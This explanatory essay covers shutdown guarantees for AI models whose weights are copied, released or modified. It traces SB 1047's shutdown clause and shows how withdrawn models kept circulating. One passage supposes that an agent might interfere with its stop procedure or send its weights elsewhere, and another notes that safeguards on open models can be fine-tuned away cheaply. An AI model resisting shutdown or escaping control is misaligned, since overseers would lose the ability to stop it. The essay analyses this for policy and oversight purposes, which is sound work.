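# Shutdown guarantees for AI models whose weights have been released, copied or modified

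## What shutting down an AI model means when copies exist

A shutdown requirement is a rule, in a statute or in a company's own safety policy, that the developer of an AI model must be able to stop it. Such rules drew a lot of attention in 2026. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, by the journalist Peter Hall, reports that a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic suggested mandatory kill switches that September, and that a bipartisan bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would oblige developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. California's legislature passed a shutdown duty in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the duty covered only the copies a developer controls, and the governor vetoed the bill. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, the legal writers Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have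 left unclear what a kill switch would shut off. Much of the trouble arises because a model is data, which people can copy.

### Weights, files and running copies

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, example after example, until calculations with them give useful answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a model is made up of billions of these numbers, and that they let anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

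A file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it into the memory of suitable chips and starts a program that uses the weights to compute answers to questions. The loaded weights are then a running copy. One file can supply thousands of running copies at once, and a popular chatbot is usually many copies behind a single web address. Ending one copy leaves the file unchanged, much as closing a word processor leaves it installed. Some models that anyone can download need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

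People can use a model either through the developer's servers or with their own copy of the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely, into seven levels, from models nobody outside the company can access to models released with their weights, code and training data. For shutdown, the important distinction is whether people can download the weights. A customer who uses a model through an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests) never receives the weights, even if the developer lets customers adapt the model through the API. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models.

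According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

### Three things people call shutdown

"Shutdown" can mean at least three things: ending the running processes, cutting off users' access, or deleting every copy of the weights. Any of these can happen without the others.

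The most literal way to shut down an AI model is to end its processes. An operator stops the program or cuts the power, and that copy stops running. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that this is probably technically trivial at a local level: "You literally unplug a cable." He said it would be almost impossible on a global scale, and even locally the defenders have to know where the system is running. Ending a process is also easy to undo, because anyone who still has the model file can load it again.

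The best-known shutdown so far cut off access to the models. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it disabled both models for every customer. The directive concerned access, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), although Rozenshtein called its effect "a global kill switch". On June 26 the government let selected US organisations have Mythos 5 back, on June 30 it lifted the controls, and on July 1 Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Anthropic must have kept the weights throughout, since a company can't switch a model back on after erasing it. Customers had no way of knowing whether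 copies kept running for Anthropic's American staff during those weeks. Anthropic's statement objected to "recalling a commercial model", but "recalling" doesn't quite fit, because customers held nothing that the company could take back.

The directive worked because only Anthropic and a few partners had the weights. As Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* put it, an export control only works on something that is kept in one place. At about the time of the ban, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights. If a government had ordered Z.ai to suspend all access a week later, Z.ai could have closed its own service, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights could have kept running the model.

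Deleting every copy of the weights is the only one of the three that would rule out a restart, and it requires finding every file. A developer that has never let its weights out can at least attempt this, backups included, but it can't after a public release. Websites that distribute models can take a page down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but it doesn't remove files that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Some releases have no page to take down. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in 2024 that the French company Mistral had released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

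Deleting a model's weight files doesn't stop a copy that is already running. The weights are loaded in the machine's memory, so the copy will keep answering until somebody ends the process.

### Stopping the machine and asking the model

Cutting power, ending a process and blocking a network connection are all external stops, which act on the equipment regardless of what the model outputs. Some proposals would build the stop into the hardware. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a keep-alive signal for data-centre chips. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

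Model compliance is a separate issue, tested by how the model behaves when told to stop. Developers can train a model to accept being stopped, so that if an operator tells it to quit while it is working as an agent (carrying out a long task with tools, on its own), it does so and doesn't try to disable the script that is about to end it.

Testing whether engineers can stop a model is different from testing whether the model will agree to stop. If they shut off a model that would have resisted, they learn only that the shutoff works. If a model agrees to stop in all of a thousand laboratory conversations, they learn something about its training, but not whether anyone could reach the machine in an emergency. An agent with enough access to its own servers might interfere with the stop procedure, or send its weights somewhere else first. That is a reason to test the external stop against a model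 that is trying to get round it, since good behaviour in conversation can't replace that test. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an external stop called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but this is a vendor describing its own product. The product removes the agent's logins, and the model behind the agent can go on running.

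An external stop is tied to a particular machine and controlled by that machine's owner, so it doesn't carry over when somebody copies a model's weights elsewhere. The new holder can shut down the copy, but the original developer can't. Trained compliance with shutdown is stored in the weights, so the copy keeps it, at least until somebody changes those weights.

### How one model becomes several

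There are four common ways to make a new model out of an old one.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its weights. People fine-tune models to teach them legal drafting or a minority language, and also to remove their safeguards. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one set, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save space. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can be small enough to run on a good desktop computer instead of a server. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so someone can distil a model without ever having them.

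A derivative is a model made from another model's weights by copying, fine-tuning, merging or compression. This definition excludes distilled students, though a statute may define the term differently.

None of this requires the original developer's cooperation or knowledge. Toh and Jain, who argue against releasing the most capable models as open weights, conclude that a safety evaluation of the original does not transfer to its derivatives. That is perhaps a little strong, since a lightly quantized copy will probably behave much like the original, but nobody can know this about a particular derivative until somebody tests it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Z.ai and so are unlikely to be hostile to open release, also warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

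### One model from training to a stranger's laptop

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a model called Heron. Copies of Heron fall into three classes according to who can stop them. A controlled copy runs on machines that Larkfield owns or rents, so Larkfield can stop it directly. A hosted copy runs on the machines of a known third party, such as a cloud provider. Larkfield could ask that party to stop the copy, or a court could order it to. An uncontrolled copy is held by someone Larkfield cannot command and may not be able to identify.

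| Stage | Where the new copies are | Class | What Larkfield can do about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One data centre that Larkfield rents, plus backups | Controlled | End the training run, delete the files |
| Server access | 300 running copies on Larkfield's machines, which customers reach through an API | Controlled | End the processes, cut off access, delete the files |
| Partner hosting | 120 running copies at a cloud company, 5 on a defence ministry's closed network | Hosted | Ask, rely on the contract, or use whatever technical stop the partner agreed to |
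| Public release | Unknown: 40,000 downloads in the first month | Mostly uncontrolled | Take down its own download page |
| A stranger's fine-tune | A student trains Heron on medical notes, quantizes it and posts the result as "Egret" | Uncontrolled | Ask the website to remove Egret, if Larkfield ever hears of it |

The hosted class is the least uniform of the three. Anthropic's June suspension included customers who reached its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. According to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, these customers got Fable 5 back soon after users of Anthropic's own platforms did, so the cut-off evidently reached the partners. By contrast, Axios reported in April, in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026), that Anthropic had told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its technology, no technical ability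 to control it and no kill switch of any kind once the Pentagon has deployed it. The claim suited Anthropic, since the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in how the military uses its models, and a lack of control would limit its ability to do so. Still, by Anthropic's account, a developer can know exactly who is running its model and have a contract with them, yet be unable to stop it.

Larkfield still controls its own 300 copies after a public release, but other people can now run copies too. The download count isn't enough to work out how many are running, because one downloaded file might be used to run no copies or a thousand. Some of the 40,000 downloaders will be well-known cloud firms that start selling access to Heron under their own names. Those copies count as hosted, since somebody identifiable runs them. A copy's class depends on who holds it, so two identical files can fall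 into different classes. For example, if Larkfield's own safety team downloads Egret to examine it, that copy is a controlled copy.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again. Theft of Larkfield's weights would be equally irreversible, though no one there would have decided on it, and a stolen copy would be uncontrolled from the start. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights.

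### What a shutdown test covers

In a shutdown test, someone carries out the stop procedure and checks its effect. Suppose Larkfield's engineers run one. They send the command, all 300 of the company's running copies stop, and the test passes.

What a test of Heron's shutdown establishes depends on what the testers checked. If they only confirmed that customers' requests now fail, they tested whether access was cut, and some processes may still be running. The testers have to inspect the machines to establish that the processes ended. If they only asked Heron to stop and it did, they tested its compliance.

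The shutdown command can't reach every copy. If the cloud partner has connected its systems to Larkfield's procedure, the same test covers 420 copies. The five on the defence ministry's closed network never receive the command, and neither does any copy on a stranger's computer. Nobody knows how many copies strangers are running, so Larkfield can't calculate the procedure's reach, meaning the share of all running copies that it can halt. If Larkfield runs the test the day before it publishes the weights and again a month later, it will get the same result both times, with all 300 connected copies stopped.

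## How California's SB 1047 limited shutdown to copies a developer controls

Larkfield's shutdown test gives the same result before and after a public release. That result would have met SB 1047's shutdown requirement, because the final bill only required a developer to be able to stop the copies it controls. Earlier versions were less clear, and people argued over the shutdown clause for much of 2024. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill that February, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments before both houses passed it in late August.

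The bill applied to very large models. Its final version covered those whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and cost more than $100 million. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to take precautions that included being able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. How much work this required depended on the definition of "full shutdown", which legislators rewrote at least three times.

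### Four definitions of full shutdown

As Wiener introduced it, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device, including rented machines, in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The drafters didn't specify which person, and they defined "person" as any individual, company or other non-governmental group, which includes a student with a downloaded copy. Read literally, the bill would have required Larkfield to be able to stop Heron on everybody's computer. A more charitable reading is that "a person" meant whoever had the duty to shut the model down.

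The amendments of June 5 narrowed this to machines held or controlled by "a nonderivative model developer" (the company that trained the original) or by someone operating a computing cluster, meaning a very large data centre. They also excluded any model received under a standard licence, which the licensor offers to everyone without negotiation. Companies normally release open weights under such licences, so the definition would not have covered Heron's 40,000 downloads. It probably would have covered the 120 copies at Larkfield's cloud partner, assuming that the partner negotiated its contract and operates a cluster. This definition came closer than any of the others to naming hosted copies.

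The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and might be liable for uses "over which they have no control", which would make it harder to release weights. The Chamber thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, and it found the new exclusion hard to interpret and inadequate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated this complaint in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on June 18, and proposed another definition, which went into the bill two days later.

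The bill now defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee wanted to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. It wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Since a shutdown mechanism in the hardware isn't copied with the weights, a developer could comply without adding anything to the file it releases.

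The committee was also closing a loophole in the June 5 text, which exempted derivative models from most of the bill's duties and counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, whoever owned it. Larkfield could have trained Heron, copied the file to other machines, and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee therefore made developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives." But every download is also an unmodified copy, so Larkfield would have had to shut down all 40,000 downloads if the bill had not limited shutdown to those "controlled by a developer."

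The committee applied the shutdown duty to fewer copies but more models. Until then, a developer could avoid the duty by showing that its model had no hazardous capabilities. The committee removed that exemption, so every covered model would need a shutdown capability.

The June definition had two faults. The phrase "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model", so a suspicious reader could still read the definition as requiring developers to stop covered models anywhere. The definition also used the words "any of", which literally meant that a developer that could stop only its own training run would have been capable of a full shutdown.

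Neither the August 22 text nor the enrolled text, the version that went to the governor, had either fault. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a full shutdown as the cessation of operation of "all of the following": the training of a covered model, "a covered model controlled by a developer", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Developers therefore had to be able to end processes, but not to delete weights. The February version had let courts order deletion or a full shutdown as a remedy. Wiener's August amendments removed the explicit mention of both, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. A court could still have issued an injunction.

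The enrolled bill does not define "controlled". It also lacks the February phrase about rented machines, though a developer surely controls a copy that it runs on a machine it rents. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a sympathetic guide to the August text, explains that copies of open weights "used by other people" after a release are not under the developer's control. The cloud partner's copies are harder to classify. Larkfield might have a contractual right to have them stopped but no means of stopping them itself, and a court would have had to decide whether that amounts to control.

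### Which modified copies counted as derivatives

The enrolled text had four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy that somebody has fine-tuned, within certain limits;
- a copy combined with other software.

Quantized copies would presumably count as copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", since the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights by exposing the model to additional data. A model distilled from another is not a copy of it, so the bill's definition of derivatives left it out.

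The bill's limits on fine-tuning are badly drafted. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. The fine-tuner became its developer and had a shutdown duty for the copies they controlled. Derivatives included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the computing thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

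Suppose Larkfield spends $2 million fine-tuning Heron for hospitals. That is too little to make the result a new covered model, and also too little to make it a derivative under the fine-tuning paragraph of that definition. Read literally, the paragraph covers only a narrow band of expensive projects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. At that price, the paragraph's computing limit of 3 × 10^25 operations corresponds to $21 million, so the paragraph would have covered only fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $21 million. If the price had dropped below about $33 million for 10^26 operations, the paragraph would have covered nothing, because no fine-tune under the computing limit could have cost $10 million.

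The other paragraphs probably cover the hospital model anyway. Although it isn't an unmodified copy, the bill treats a fine-tuned model as a kind of copy, and Larkfield can't put this one into service without combining it with other software, such as the program that passes it doctors' questions. That would make it a derivative under the software paragraph. If Larkfield also gives the model access to a drug database, it has made a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, so the paragraph on those modifications arguably applies too. A lawyer for the other side would reply that nearly every working model is combined with software, so this reading makes the $10 million figure irrelevant, and courts dislike readings that make part of a statute pointless.

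Probably no one meant to exclude cheap fine-tunes from the definition of a derivative. The committee's June text had no minimum cost, so it counted every fine-tune up to 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. The $10 million minimum was added in August. Calvin explained that it protected people who fine-tune models, because anyone who spent less would not be a "developer" and would have no obligations. He added that only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, since open models may have had an unknown amount before release. Neither point required cheap fine-tunes to stop being derivatives of the original model. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The drafters most likely copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model into the definition of a derivative, where it has the opposite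 effect of excluding cheap fine-tunes.

The committee worried that the original developer remained responsible for the model's safety after any fine-tuning below the threshold, even though that fine-tuning could use nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. It doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of a model modified in this way. OpenAI had told customers that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

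This comparison is rough, as the committee partly acknowledged. The leak may be unreliable, and a change in behaviour may be only a change in tone. But the gap is so large that the figures could be off by a factor of a thousand and the threshold would still be wrong. The committee's remedy was to let regulators adjust the numbers from 2027 as evidence came in about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

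The threshold mattered less for shutdown than for safety. Larkfield had no duty to shut down other people's fine-tunes of Heron, whether they were above or below the threshold, because it didn't control them. The threshold only determined whether the fine-tuner had to be able to shut down its own copies.

### The cluster operator's switch

Section 22604 of the bill gave a shutdown duty to a second group of companies, those that operated computing clusters. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with very fast connections between them that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That capacity would take between 50,000 and 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At full capacity, a cluster of the minimum size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under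 twelve days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to find out who the customer was and how they were paying, assess whether they intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

A cluster operator's shutdown duty depended on how much computing power a customer used, but once it applied, it covered every model the customer ran on the cluster. That included stolen or fine-tuned models, models trained by someone else, and models that didn't meet the bill's definition of a covered model. This was the bill's only requirement that someone be able to shut down copies outside their developer's control.

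It isn't clear how big a customer had to be for the section to apply. The section has no time limit, so a customer with a thousand chips might have qualified, since those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three years. A company could also make a covered model by fine-tuning, with less than a third of that computing power and for just over $10 million, so a strict reader might use that lower threshold. The section didn't apply to a company that ran its own cluster for its own purposes, because such a company had no customer.

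The section also does not specify when an operator should use its shutdown switch. The February version mentioned "the event of an emergency", but the committee removed those words in June without adding another condition. In practice, an operator would have waited for a court order, or acted on its own judgement and risked a dispute with a very large customer.

For a first violation, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $50,000 from a cluster operator, which is very little for such a company. Developers would have faced much larger penalties, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, but only if the violation had already caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer with no working shutdown could therefore have gone for years without a fine. The bill did require a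 yearly outside audit from 2026 that would have covered the shutdown duty, but it did not require a shutdown test.

### Duties before release

Only some of the developer's duties in section 22603 were limited to derivatives it controlled. A developer had to protect a covered model and the derivatives it controlled against theft and tampering. It also had to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident affecting any of them within 72 hours of learning of it. But the release rules in subdivisions (b) and (c) covered all derivatives.

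Before publishing Heron, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, Larkfield would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care that safeguards would prevent critical harms by Heron and its derivatives, and that people could trace an action by any of these models to the model responsible. Subdivision (c) would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that Heron or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

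Larkfield would not have needed to be able to shut down Egret, the stranger's fine-tune, but before releasing the weights it would have had to consider what people like Egret's maker might do with them. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that determined people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might therefore find an unrestricted release of a dangerous model careless. This is further evidence that the drafters meant to count cheap fine-tunes as derivatives, since the release rules would otherwise have missed the most obvious way of turning a safe model into a dangerous one.

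The release rules also had an exception. Larkfield was not liable if a criminal could have done the same harm without Heron, because Larkfield's release had then not "materially enabled" it.

### Five copies under the bill

Here is how the shutdown duties would have applied to five copies of Heron, on the assumption that Heron is a covered model.

| Copy | Covered model or derivative? | Must Larkfield be able to stop it? | Must a cluster operator be able to stop it? |
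|---|---|---|---|
| Heron on Larkfield's rented servers, never released | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Larkfield rents enough machines to train a covered model |
| Larkfield's own $2 million fine-tune | Probably, through the software paragraph | Probably | Yes, on the same condition |
| A stolen copy | Yes, an unmodified copy | No | Only if the thief is a very large customer |
| A download on a few rented chips | Yes, an unmodified copy | No | No |
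| A download run by a customer who rents most of a giant cluster | Yes, an unmodified copy | No | Yes |

The $2 million fine-tune is a difficult case because Larkfield controls it completely. If the software paragraph failed in court, a developer could have exempted its main model from the shutdown clause by training it a little more, much like the copying loophole the committee had closed in June. Larkfield would still have been able to turn the model off, but it would have had no legal duty to maintain that ability.

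Before the copy was stolen, Larkfield must have had reasonable security that was appropriate to the risks and took sophisticated attackers into account. After the theft, it must report the theft if it demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm. Nobody has to be able to shut down the stolen copy unless the thief runs it on someone else's computing cluster and is a large enough customer to trigger the operator's shutdown duty.

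SB 1047 would not have required anyone to be able to shut down a downloaded copy running on a few rented chips. The company renting out the chips could cut the customer off, and might do so if they stopped paying. But section 22604 did not cover customers anywhere near that small, so the company would not have had to know who they were or what they were running. This situation would probably have been common after any popular release, since running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

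If the giant customer in the last row had trained its own covered model, it would have been a developer too. The enrolled bill's definition covers derivatives controlled by "a developer" and does not explicitly require that developer to have trained the original. The customer would therefore arguably have needed to be able to stop its copy of Heron as well.

### The argument over released copies

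Wiener consistently said that the shutdown clause applied only to models in a developer's possession. He said so at a town hall before the June amendments and promised to make this clearer, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He made the same point in a July 1 letter to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that Senator Wiener was wrong about his own bill. The firm wrote that the shutdown requirement, as then worded, applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not", and that it applied to derivatives only if a developer controlled them. The firm had found a real fault in the June wording, though it also had a lot of money at stake, with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers.

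The firm's reading was still not the best one. The same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a download of Heron belonged under the paragraph with the control limit. For the firm to be right, a download had to count as both "a covered model" and a copy of a covered model. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had argued that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, since developers can't control models after release. Brookings accused the bill's opponents of several misrepresentations, but it was less sure about this one and allowed that the wording could have caused confusion. It also claimed that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required developer control, which is hard to reconcile with the unspecified "person" in the February definition.

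Andreessen Horowitz had two further objections, which didn't depend on the missing words. It argued that criminals could exploit a kill switch as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption. This is a serious worry if the switch is inside the model, because it would travel with every copy. The worry is weaker if the switch is in the data centre, where operators can already turn machines off, though a single command that stops every copy would still attract hackers. The firm also complained that developers would have to build the switch before training, when they couldn't yet know whether the model would be a covered one. But a company about to spend $100 million on computing power has presumably budgeted for it, so it could probably predict whether the model would be covered.

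The August amendments addressed the complaint about the bill's wording by limiting the shutdown duty, for both covered models and derivatives, to those that a developer controls. By then Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, had objected to exempting released copies at all. He had always read the clause as exempting them, so he regarded the June 5 changes to it as a clarification. His objection was that a shutdown duty exists so that somebody can stop a dangerous model, and nobody can once the weights are public. Open models "cannot comply with the actual safety need", he wrote, and so they got an exception. He also objected that a developer no longer owed incident reports once somebody had copied the weights, an exception he thought "actually undermines the safety purpose".

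The exemption did fall on the copies that are hardest to stop, but it's difficult to see how the shutdown clause could have covered them. A developer can't stop a copy it doesn't control, so a duty to do so would have been a ban on releasing the weights of any covered model. It would also have put a developer in breach as soon as somebody stole its weights, however good its security had been. Legislators instead chose a conditional ban, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

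That rule makes up for the missing shutdown switch only if the developer's tests find the danger before the weights are published. People want a shutdown for cases the tests miss, and for an open-weight model the bill then offered only the cluster operators' switches. Mowshowitz's criticism therefore holds for any model that turns out to be more dangerous than its developer reasonably believed.

### The veto

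Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. By then the press was describing the shutdown clause accurately. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill would have required firms to be able to turn off models "they directly control".

Governor Newsom (2024) did not cite the clause among his reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill might give people "a false sense of security" about how well AI was controlled. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about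 how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, didn't believe Newsom's main reason for the veto, since a bill that also covered small companies would have met even more resistance. He objected more substantially to Newsom's preference for regulating how people use AI. A rule about use has to be enforceable against the user, and a developer that has published its weights can't control what people do with them. If a model proves dangerous after release, he wrote, "You can't take the model back".

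Newsom's remark about false security would have applied to the shutdown clause at least as well as to the size threshold. Readers might easily have assumed that a "full shutdown" capability could stop every copy of a model, but for an open-weight model it might have stopped only a small fraction of the running copies. Because the bill never took effect, no court had to decide what "controlled" meant or whether a $2 million fine-tune was a derivative.

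## How released weights spread and whether copies can be traced

SB 1047 would have made Larkfield responsible for stopping only the copies of Heron it controlled. How much such a shutdown would miss depends on how many other copies people are running and whether anyone could find them.

### How copies leave a developer's control

Most uncontrolled copies begin with a public release. The developer posts the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, and anyone who downloads them can pass them on. Some people upload them again under their own accounts, with or without changes.

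Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. In a leak, somebody with access to the weights publishes them, as happened with Mistral's Miqu-70B. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, later confirmed from the leaked weights that Miqu was derived from Meta's Llama 2. A developer will usually hear about a leak because the file is public. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of confirmed thefts in Bengio and colleagues' report is only weak evidence that none has happened.

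A hosting company may get a model through a contract, as Larkfield's cloud partner did, or download an open-weight model like anyone else. Hosts advertise the models they run, so theirs are the easiest outside copies to find.

### What two withdrawals achieved

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model fine-tuned from Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Within hours they deleted it from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. In an apology that Android Authority reproduced, they said they had "accidentally missed" a mandatory toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded the model, and 404 Media reported that they had re-uploaded it to both sites.

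The hosting company OctoAI put WizardLM online at almost the same time that Microsoft withdrew it. Later that week OctoAI was still inviting customers to try the model, but under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone looking for WizardLM in its catalogue could easily have missed it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model in circulation since 2022, was trained on data from LAION, a collection in which researchers had found child abuse images. A Stanford researcher wanted models that could still produce such images taken out of distribution. The New York company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A report in the AI Incident Database noted that the model was still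 available on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of derivatives.

After the deletion, a user who tried to download the model got an error page and couldn't reach the form for accepting its licence, according to aki0327's Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Another user replied with the address of a page that had the same content. By November 2025 that page, which belonged to a Hugging Face account with a single member, showed 2.36 million downloads. In July 2026 Hugging Face also still hosted an archival re-upload on its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page.

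DeepInfra, a hosting company, was still selling access to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in September 2025, a year after the withdrawal. It later switched customers to a newer model, citing "low usage" on its *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* page.

Deleting the original page therefore closes one source of new downloads. It also breaks links and any software that fetches the model from that address, and some newcomers will give up. But it doesn't affect existing copies, including derivatives. Microsoft acted within hours and Runway after about two years, and neither was fast enough to stop copies from spreading. The reports describe companies deleting their own pages, so they don't show how much a determined effort to remove the re-uploads would achieve.

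Announcing a withdrawal in advance can prompt users to copy the models elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai said it would ban models that imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding and re-uploading models that Civitai had removed.

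### Counting derivatives

Researchers can count the derivatives that people publish, but not private copies. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. Uploaders there can tag a model with its parent and the kind of change they made. The researchers used these tags to build family trees and found 191,072 links between a model and its fine-tune, so about one model in ten was tagged as a fine-tune of another.

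IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared derivatives across five generations. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions came directly from IBM's original. The other 128 all descended from two of those fine-tunes, so a search limited to direct derivatives would have missed most of the family. Many model family trees are broad and shallow, but a few models are nearly 40 generations removed from the original.

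Information about a model's origin also gets lost as people make derivatives. A parent model's documentation is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and software generated the documentation for about 30 percent of derivatives. The licence also changes in about 15 percent of cases, usually to a more permissive one. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms, but when a derivative carries a different licence, it is most often one of two standard open-source licences with no such rule. A developer that uses licence terms to track copies should expect many people to ignore them.

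These trees are a lower bound because Laufer and colleagues could only use relationships that uploaders had declared. By July 2026 Hugging Face had grown by more than half, to 2.9 million models (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Their paper, *modelDNA*, cites an earlier survey in which more than 60 percent of models had no documented parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch, so the figure isn't a count of hidden derivatives.

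People also download many modified models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models accounted for 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads, models with continued pretraining (longer training on general text) for 16 percent, and quantized models for 4 percent. At least 7 percent of downloads were of models modified more than once. Even a shutdown procedure that reached every unmodified download would miss all of these modified models.

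### How far the circulating models trail closed ones

Released models are a few months behind closed ones. If the gap were years, it might not matter much that nobody can recall them. A timeline in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, runs from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Amazon and the Chinese company Moonshot have since released stronger models.

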